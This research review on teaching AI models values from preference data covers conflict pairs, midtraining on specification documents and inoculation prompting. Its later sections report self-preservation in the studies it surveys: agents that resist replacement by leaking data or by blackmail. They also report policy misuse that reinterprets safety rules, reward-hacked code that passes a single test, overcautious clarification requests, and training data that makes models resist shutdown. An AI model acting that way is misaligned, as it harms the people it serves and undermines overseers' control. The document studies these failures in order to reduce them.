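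One such pair is a cheap American cheese and an expensive American product. The odds in favour of "American" rise fivefold, to 54 to 1, if the shopper takes the expensive product, and fall to 6 to 1 if the shopper takes the cheese. Someone who cares only about origin will choose each about half the time, so a single answer may mislead. One answer of each kind multiplies the odds in favour of "American" by (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.8.

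A yes-or-no question can be quicker. "Would you buy this expensive American cheddar?" should get a yes under "American" and a no under "cheap and American", so either answer shifts the odds by a factor of 9. This is a good reason to include refusals in the data. The calculation assumes that the shopper refuses whatever falls outside their values, but someone who merely leans towards cheap products might still say yes.

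### How many conflict pairs it takes

When two explanations predict opposite choices, each answer multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The number of answers needed to overturn prior odds is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{prior odds})}{\ln 9}$$

"Cheap" starts ahead of "American" by 2 to 1, so one correct answer is enough to put "American" ahead. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 takes four, and overcoming odds of a million to 1 takes seven. Each mistaken answer cancels a correct one, so these figures are the number of correct answers minus the number of mistaken ones. At 90% reliability, the shopper needs to give about five answers to have four more correct than mistaken.

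The number of answers needed rises steeply as answers become less reliable. If the shopper follows their value only 70% of the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, and mistakes cancel more of the correct answers. Overturning odds of 1,000 to 1 then takes more than twenty answers. People may also be least reliable on conflict pairs, because neither option has everything they might want.

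An even split is also informative. If the shopper chooses the expensive American product in five of ten conflict pairs and the cheap import in the other five, the odds of "cheap and American" over "American" increase by a factor of 165.

### Why training can need many more

The formula describes a learner that applies Bayes' rule, but gradient descent lowers the average loss over all the examples. The number of conflict pairs therefore matters, and so does the share of the examples they make up.

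Suppose a model scores products with one weight for "cheap" and one for "American", both starting at zero. Its prediction depends on the sum of the weights for an ambiguous pair and on their difference for a conflict pair. If 10 of 1,000 training pairs are conflict pairs, gradient descent initially changes the sum 99 times as fast as the difference. By the time the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the shopper's usual choice in the ambiguous pairs, it assigns only 0.51 to the usual choice in the conflict pairs. Ten conflict answers, including one mistake, would shift a Bayesian learner's odds between the two explanations by a factor of 43 million.

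This small model would eventually learn the right explanation, but the average loss would have almost levelled off long before then. Larger models may never learn it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result about Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result is that a model trained this way can keep relying on a misleading feature however many comparisons it receives from the same source. The feature may predict the preferred answer directly, or it may be correlated with the features that matter, and more data of the same kind changes neither relationship.

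Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, with the winner assigned at random. For a shopper who cares only about origin, a cheap and an expensive American product would be a tie. The average push that a tie gives to the weights is

$$g = \frac{b}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

Here d is the difference between the two answers in the irrelevant features, m is the difference between the scores the model currently gives them, and b is a constant of the training method. If the model already scores the answers equally, m is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest score differences.

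The researchers tested this on a small language model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. With 500 ties picked by score difference, the model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. Even 300 ties picked by score difference worked better than 750 random ones. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had invented the hotels, but a designer with real data would first have to decide which details are irrelevant.

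### Robots that learned the wrong feature

Researchers who train robots from comparisons call it *causal confusion* when a learned reward depends on something that merely accompanied the reason for a choice. In an early systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

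| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so "closer to the mouth" and "further back" predicted nearly the same choices. The reward model learned something like "further back", and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Attempts that overshot the mouth would have provided pairs for which the two explanations predicted different choices, but the data contained few such attempts.

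When the simulated users chose less consistently, the robots' performance collapsed, but the reward models still scored high on accuracy, the usual test. Tien and colleagues also tried repeatedly labelling the robots' latest attempts during training and retraining the reward model on them. The robots still did badly after 50 rounds, even though their attempts should have exposed the reward model's errors. That experiment was preliminary, and the researchers didn't select the comparisons on which different explanations disagree.

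In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately made two explanations fit the same training data. A robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger one was always red. A standard reward model that learned from images judged about 83% of new pairs of this kind correctly, but only 17% once the researchers swapped the colours, because it had mostly learned to favour red.

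In a version with numerical descriptions instead of images, Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task, and the standard models improved only marginally. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which ambiguous pairs give a neural network no evidence for one explanation over another, because the candidate explanations predict those choices equally well.

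### Crossed designs

A *crossed design* includes every combination of the features, so no feature always accompanies another. Two prices and two origins give four kinds of product, and the first six rows of the table of predictions show the six ways to pair them. Together, these pairs separate "cheap", "American" and "cheap and American". The seventh row is needed to separate "cheap and American" from "only these four cheeses", because a design that crosses only price and origin cannot distinguish one cheap American product from another.

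The features have to vary independently within every domain the data cover. Hwang and colleagues also trained one reward model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two. With images, its accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 53%, up from 17% with only two tasks. "Red" no longer fitted all the data, but "red when picking, blue when pushing" still did, because the model also received a description of each task. Varying the larger cube's colour within each task would have ruled that explanation out. Likewise, if all the American cheeses in a data set are cheap and all the American pasta is expensive, a model could learn a different value for each food.

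Finding out how broadly the user is thrifty requires choices outside cheese, where "thrifty only about cheese" makes no prediction. These choices should come from several different areas, since ten choices of pasta would not rule out "thrifty about food".

Crossing every feature with every other soon becomes impractical. Ten features with two levels each, about as many as Wojtowicz and colleagues found for films, give 1,024 kinds of option and 523,776 possible pairs. The designer can assign the features at random instead. Suppose each feature is present in half the options, independently of the others. For any two features, about an eighth of the pairs will be conflict pairs, in which one option has only the first feature and the other has only the second. A thousand random pairs will therefore contain about 125 conflict pairs for each of the 45 combinations of two features. Explanations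 that combine several features, like "cheap and American", need additional checks.

Real products don't combine features and prices at random, and some of the combinations that don't occur look strange. A shopper who sees a truffle at the price of a potato may refuse it because they suspect it's fake, and that refusal isn't evidence about whether they are thrifty. A designer who uses odd combinations to rule out some explanations can therefore introduce others.

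### Pairs that differ in one feature

The options in a matched pair are as similar as possible except for one feature, for example the same cheese at two prices. Matched pairs measure whether that feature matters at all, whereas conflict pairs measure which of two features matters more.

With text, developers usually ask a language model to rewrite an answer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then make an answer better or worse in one of them. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie, since neither answer helped with that question. This taught the reward model to ignore differences in length and style without anyone having to list those differences.

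On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new method raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 82.5%. Most of the advantage over that method came from questions about safety and reasoning. The two methods differed little on ordinary chat, and in some versions the new one did slightly worse.

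Rewriting an answer seldom changes only one thing. A clearer answer may also be longer, and Srivastava and colleagues found that even a paraphrase can alter the content by accident. Attaching the answers to unrelated questions avoids this because it leaves their text unchanged. Length is especially hard to isolate because, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. The paper instead trains the reward model to give scores that are statistically independent of length. In a related approach, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the model. Such methods need no new pairs, but independence is a weaker requirement than giving the same score to two answers that differ only in length.

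Other researchers try to make the edits more reliable. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitution rules instead of free rewriting, and leaves an example unchanged if no valid edit exists. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one language model writes the new answer and a different one judges the pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the first model tries again, and the researchers drop the item after a fixed number of failed attempts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to one answer and removes it from another, which guards against effects of the editing itself.

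### Choosing the next question

When a user's time is short, the order of the questions matters. *Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the explanation, on average over the possible answers. It uses *entropy*, written H, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes and 0.47 bits for a 90% chance. For a question x with possible answers y,

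$$\text{EIG}(x) = H\Big[\sum_h P(h)\,P(y \mid h, x)\Big] - \sum_h P(h)\,H\big[P(y \mid h, x)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the explanation.

With the original priors, the shopper has a 38% chance of choosing an expensive American product over a cheap import, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. The average entropy under the separate explanations is 0.52 bits, so the expected gain is 0.44 bits. No other pair in the table exceeds 0.15 bits, and the ambiguous pair gives exactly 0. The designer should therefore start with the conflict pair.

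After the user has chosen the American product twice, offering the same pair again would give only 0.10 bits of information. Every other pair in the table would give less, but the yes-or-no question about the expensive American cheddar would be better, at 0.23 bits.

The formula also works for larger menus, and it shows that adding an option can make a menu less informative. Suppose that 90% of the time the shopper takes one of the options their value favours, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. If the designer adds an expensive import to the conflict pair, the initial gain rises from 0.44 to 0.60 bits, partly because the shopper now sometimes picks the import by mistake, and neither "cheap" nor "American" favours it. If the designer also adds one of the four cheeses, the gain falls to 0.28 bits, because the shopper would take the cheese about half the time and that choice fits every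 explanation.

Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer can waste questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game in which a player has to identify a famous person. Nobody can predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but knowing who the person is would barely help predict the answer, so the answer reveals almost nothing about who they are. "Is this person European?" is about as unpredictable but much more useful, because who the person is determines the answer.

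Choudhury and colleagues had language models play this game with 20 questions. The program prompted the model for possible solutions and candidate questions, discarded solutions that contradicted earlier answers, and calculated the expected gain of each question. With GPT-4o and animals as the targets, the success rate was 93%, compared with 45% when the model simply made up its own questions. Without the step that discards contradictory solutions, the rate was 25%, so choosing questions carefully is of little use if the learner doesn't use the answers to rule out solutions.

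The improvement was smaller for preferences. In a test with 200 film viewers simulated by a language model, asking five questions chosen by expected gain led to somewhat better recommendations than asking the model's own questions. Asking the questions whose answers were most uncertain brought no improvement.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* also found a modest benefit. Its method asks five of 15 possible questions about how a user wants an assistant to respond. On a scale from 0% (knowing nothing about the user) to 100% (knowing all their preferences), it scored between 77% and 87% on four kinds of task. Assuming that everyone has average preferences, without asking anything, scored between 72% and 82%. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question compared with choosing them at random. These users were simulated too, and real ones would give less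 consistent answers.

Questions add less when the prior is already good, which may be why they helped less here than in the guessing game. The average user is a reasonable first guess about a new user, but the guessing game has no average animal to start from.

Exact calculation becomes impractical when the answers are long texts. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), a paper on choosing the best of several language models with few human judgments, derives an approximation that favours questions on which the plausible candidate models give dissimilar responses. To find conflict pairs with the same rule, a designer can ask a model to answer as if each explanation in turn were true, then keep the prompts on which its answers differ most.

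### Setting written values against each other

Companies also describe the values they want in a *model specification*, a document of principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Most requests don't separate these principles, because one response satisfies them all. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic researchers had found in responses from Claude models.

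Asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit. Zhang and colleagues scored twelve models' responses to this and other requests from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and measured disagreement by how widely the scores spread. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

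Disagreement also pointed to problems in the specification. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models they tested broke OpenAI's published specification 5 to 13 times as often on requests with high disagreement. Many of these requests exposed a contradiction. For example, under the specification, models should assume good intentions and also avoid enabling harm, which conflict when a risky question could come from a genuine researcher.

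The requests have some of the faults of other artificial pairs. Language models wrote them, the values came from Claude's own conversations, and Claude models did most of the scoring, so values that matter less to Claude may be missing or misjudged. The models also differ in their original training, so the specifications can't explain all of their disagreement.

A designer can generate thousands of conflict pairs, but labelling them still requires deciding which value should take priority, and OpenAI's specification may not settle that. When three language models judged whether responses complied with the specification, they agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), often because they interpreted the same principle differently.

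## Giving the learner the reason behind the choices

Even a careful designer can't write conflict pairs for every situation a model will meet, so several explanations may fit the data equally well. In that case, only their priors determine which one the model learns. The designer's remaining option is to change those priors, most directly by telling the model the reason for the choices.

### Documents that explain the cheese

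Li and colleagues do this with *model spec midtraining*. Midtraining comes between a model's original training on general text and the fine-tuning that makes it an assistant. During this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents, such as product reviews and reports, that discuss its specification and describe what the assistant values and why.

For the cheese experiment, the researchers wrote two specifications with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explains the preferences by affordability and the other by support for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, each on documents about a different specification. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese transcripts.

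The first model preferred affordable items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, which the cheese transcripts did not cover. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly.

The experiment tests the role of the prior. Both models saw the same transcripts, so each explanation had the same likelihood in both, and only the documents can account for the different results.

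For the same reason, it doesn't test the size principle. Suppose "cheap" allowed twice as many cheeses as "American". The size principle would then favour "American" by the same factor in both models, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. A test of the principle would keep the documents fixed and vary how many cheeses each value allows.

### What the cheese training adds

The documents state outright that the assistant values affordability, so a model could learn the value from them and ignore the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment on six models, with and without the documents and with and without the cheese training. They then calculated the interaction between the two:

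$$I = T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

T measures how strongly a model shows the value. If I is positive, the combined effect of the documents and the cheese training is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

| Model | Interaction, affordability | Interaction, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
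| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions are clearly positive and a seventh, Gemma's for America, is barely so. The other five are too close to zero to tell whether there is an interaction. In Llama and OLMo, cheese training alone produced as much preference for affordability as cheese training preceded by the documents. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the copies trained on the pro-American documents were more pro-American without the cheese training than with it. Cheese training apparently also made the copies without the documents less pro-American, since these interactions are not negative. The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were not public, and it used one training run per condition where Li and colleagues used four.

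The documents may have changed the prior even if the interaction is small. Suppose that, before this training, the probability is 0.90 that the assistant has no preferences, 0.06 that it has preferences only about cheese, 0.02 that it values affordability, and 0.02 that it values America. The cheese transcripts rule out the first possibility, which raises the probability that it values affordability from 0.02 to 0.20.

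If the documents make affordability ten times as plausible relative to the rest, its probability is 0.17 with the documents alone and 0.71 with both the documents and the cheese, so I is about 0.36. If they make it a thousand times as plausible, the documents alone raise its probability to 0.95, so the cheese can add very little and I is about −0.14. Very persuasive documents therefore produce a negative interaction even in an ideal learner.

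Baines and colleagues found strong evidence that the documents affect a model's values even without the cheese training. This effect doesn't show that the documents changed how the model interpreted the cheese training, though a designer who only wants the model to hold a value may not mind where it came from.

### Reducing harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method on *agents*, models that act by using tools. In the test, a company's email assistant discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. The specification explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, so the test was very different from the training.

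The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The last two columns give the results from Baines and colleagues, who remeasured the published models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, measured again | Qwen3-32B, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% | 67% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% | 48% | 14% |
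| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% | 3% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the reasoned examples, and in the second measurement the documents reduced the rate by only three more points. For both models, however, documents followed by examples without reasoning worked better than reasoned examples alone.

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues varied this number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples for a similar result, and Qwen3 needed 10 times fewer if the examples included reasoning. With the largest numbers of examples, Qwen3 did equally well with or without the documents, taking almost no harmful actions.

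We would expect this convergence from Bayes' rule, because a prior matters less as evidence accumulates. But this holds only when the evidence fits one explanation better than another. Responses that state their reasons can provide such evidence.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another added the values behind each rule, and a third added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The total amount of training text was the same for all three.

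Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also checked the models' reasoning for *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule without a stated reason is consistent with several explanations of what its author wanted. Each added subrule eliminates some of these explanations, much as a conflict pair does, but only for the cases it covers. A reason also applies to cases that nobody listed, which may be why reasons prevented more misuse than subrules did. The advantage is clear only for Qwen2.5, because Qwen3 rarely misused the rules to begin with.

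### When later examples contradict the documents

The cheese experiment measured one value with questions about products and the other with questions about politics. Baines and colleagues designed a cleaner test in a fictional world, where a clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow an egalitarian charter, which never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit.

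The researchers then trained both copies on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and the profit motive gave the same answer. The documents determined which of the two explanations each copy adopted. When tested on cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

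Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of midtraining is brittle. But in Bayesian terms, 164 conflict examples are strong evidence, since as few as seven can overturn odds of a million to one. An ideal learner would have switched completely, so the second model kept more of its original motive than the data justified. The practical danger remains, because a small share of badly chosen examples can undo what the documents taught.

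After the switch, the first model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, but it gave most assignments to the cheapest crew.

The agents behaved similarly. After Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples with harmful ones, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still gave considerable protection, since the rate without them was 65%.

The documents helped less with rules that the training examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the training examples covered only five of the seven charter clauses that can decide an assignment. On the other two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses in general terms without working through cases. Some of the apparent learning from reasons may therefore come from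 the worked cases in the documents.

### What lasts through further training

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it a value, often on unrelated tasks. This later training can make real networks lose what they learned earlier, even though unrelated examples would not change a Bayesian learner's odds.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They scored both copies on 26 questions about animal welfare, then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated conversations.

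| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

Most of the documents' advantage disappeared within the first 2,500 examples. The rest disappeared because the other model improved, although none of the later data was about animals. General practice in answering questions also raised the score of a model with no compassion training, so the test partly measures that skill. The documents contained 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, so the early lead doesn't show that documents are the better format.

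One effect did survive further fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents was more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned human welfare, so the model had learned a broader value than its training data covered.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another copy on documents about systems that choose badly. They then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the first model did better, as expected. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, neither model behaved consistently better than the other.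 Unlike in Li and colleagues' method, the later training contained no safety examples that the documents could help the model interpret.

Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution, which describes the intended character of its Claude models, combined with stories about admirable AI systems. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this combination reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good responses, but the rewards here were for harmless behaviour, which is consistent with the documents. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't establish which difference mattered.

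Google DeepMind applied the approach to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents about Gemini's intended traits and then chat examples that showed those traits. The chat examples improved behaviour on all four safety tests, which were unlike the training conversations. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the examples. But the team got no good results from midtraining for many weeks, and its early models could list the traits but did not reliably act on them.

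To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team wrote examples with unclear requests, but the model began to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples fit "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" equally well. The traits document that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them, though the team didn't test the effect of these explanations separately.

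### Reasons inside the examples

A designer can also put the reasons into the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has a chance to act unethically and doesn't. This reduced harmful behaviour on similar tests only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript, but explained its decision more often. The rate of harmful behaviour fell to about 3%.

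An assistant that does its task without comment may have rejected the unethical option or never considered it. The transcript would look the same in both cases unless the assistant stated its reason. The instruction could also have improved the responses in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from the reasons.

The reasons also carried over between situations. In another set of conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these improved the model as much as training on transcripts about the assistant's own dilemmas, and took about one twenty-eighth as much text.

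Written reasons could help with preference pairs in the same way. Suppose a shopper takes a cheap American cheese over an expensive import. The choice alone favours neither price nor origin as the explanation, but the shopper adds, "It was cheaper." If someone who cares about price would say this 80% of the time, and someone who cares about origin 10% of the time, the remark favours price by 8 to 1.

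Bradley-Terry training would not use the remark, because its formula includes only the two answers and which one the user chose. The designer has to add the reason to the model in another way, such as through a prior on the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with the corrections people made to their inferred preferences, which improved predictions in most but not all cases.

Pairs without reasons may add little to good demonstrations. Google DeepMind tried training on pairs in which one answer showed a trait and the other, written from instructions that didn't mention it, did not. This sometimes worked slightly better than demonstrations alone, but not consistently, and the training was harder to keep stable.

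### Explaining away an unwanted trait

Sometimes the examples show behaviour the designer doesn't want, and replacing them would be impractical. *Inoculation prompting* gives the model a different reason for that behaviour. The designer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered without capitals, though often still in Spanish.

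Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this. Suppose an ordinary assistant answers an English question in Spanish with probability 0.001, and an assistant with a habit of speaking Spanish does so with probability 0.9. Each Spanish answer then favours the habit by 900 to 1. If the prompt asks for Spanish, an ordinary assistant that follows instructions also answers in Spanish with probability of about 0.9, so the answer favours neither explanation. If the answer is also in capital letters, the capitals are still evidence of a habit, because the prompt didn't ask for them.

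Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction that makes the behaviour less surprising during training reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. In one test, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after this training but not before it.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three training datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code didn't have this effect.

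Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems in a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* and published in the same month. One closely resembles the cheese example. In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings, so a model could learn to predict ratings from that word alone. The researchers told the model during training to rate such reviews higher, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

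In another experiment, they trained a model entirely on programs written only to pass one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. It had evidently learned something about programming from the bad examples without adopting their main fault.

Designers can often screen instructions before training, because those that most strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model tended to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

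The main limitation is that the designer has to think of the unwanted explanation before writing an instruction to inoculate against it. In the restaurant experiment, instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. A broad instruction about malice covers more kinds of harm, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning that a user chose items because they were cheap when the real reason was their origin.

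Inoculation can also leave the behaviour tied to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models seemed well behaved on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The training data fit both "misbehaves when asked to" and "misbehaves after an opening line of this kind", and the models had partly learned the second. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

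*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combines inoculation with midtraining. It adds a special tag to training data containing harmful advice, to keep that advice from affecting the model elsewhere. Harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German or Shakespearean English, still carried over to other conversations, but the misalignment carried over less. Ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed the misalignment more effectively.

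## Checking which explanation the model learned

Conflict pairs and stated reasons make the model more likely to learn the intended explanation, but they don't guarantee it, so the designer has to test the finished model. A test set built the same way as the training data is not enough, because explanations that make the same predictions on the training data will usually make the same predictions on the test data too.

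### A perfect score with the wrong value

Suppose a designer wants a model to recommend American products and trains it on 1,000 pairs in which the user chooses a cheap American cheese over an expensive imported one. The designer has held out 20 more pairs of this kind and written 40 conflict pairs. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how many times out of 20 the model picks the American product, and how many times each explanation predicts it would if it follows its value 90% of the time.

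| Pair | American | Cheap | Cheap, only for cheese | None of these | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap American cheese, expensive imported cheese | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Expensive American cheese, cheap imported cheese | 18 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Other groceries, expensive American and cheap imported | 18 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The trained model gets all 20 of the held-out pairs right, so its accuracy on an ordinary test would be 100%. On the conflict pairs, it picks the American product only 5 times in 40. Over all 60 choices, "cheap" has a likelihood 175 times that of "cheap, only for cheese" and about 35 billion times that of "none of these". The intended value, "American", has a lower likelihood than even "none of these".

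"Cheap" describes the model's current choices, but the model may not have learned all of this behavior from the data. Before training, it already chose the cheap import in 16 of the 20 pairs of other groceries, and training barely changed that. The clear change is in cheese, where it chose the American option 10 times before training and 2 times after. This pattern is plausible, since untrained models often predict that everyone will choose the cheapest option.

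Real reward models fail in the same way. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can look successful on familiar data and still fail on other preference data sets.

### The test, step by step

1. Before training, write down what each explanation predicts for every test pair. Include "none of these", which gives both options an even chance.
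2. Set aside conflict pairs from the training field and from several other fields. They should use products and wording that the training data don't contain.
3. Give the test to the untrained model, and to a control model trained on similar data in which the value plays no part.
4. Train several copies of the model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Test each copy.
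5. Score every explanation on each copy separately. For comparisons, the score is the likelihood of the copy's choices. For yes-or-no answers, the F1 score from the number game also works.

Writing the predictions first matters because a designer who has seen the results can easily find an explanation that fits them, while predicting them is much harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 21 machine learning researchers read small training sets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour elsewhere. They chose from eight possible effects, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if in the nineteenth century, and 63% of their choices were effects the data really had. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time because many of the sets had several effects.

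GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because 67% of the sets had the same effect, making models more likely to resist shutdown. A forecaster who always predicted that effect would have beaten the researchers, so any forecast should be more accurate than that baseline. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with unexpected effects, so people may do better with ordinary data.

The control model is necessary because fine-tuning also changes models in ways unrelated to the value in the data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how the other traits changed. Some changes recurred whichever trait they strengthened. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, these changes made it more like its base version, the model before it was trained to be an assistant. Without a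 control, a designer could mistake such a change for something the model learned from the data.

### Repeating the training

A single training run can give a misleading result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed. Ye and colleagues also found that some of the side effects they had observed disappeared when they repeated the training.

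The seed used in a model's original training can matter even more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on facts about the positions of cities, such as the distances between them. The models differed only in this seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

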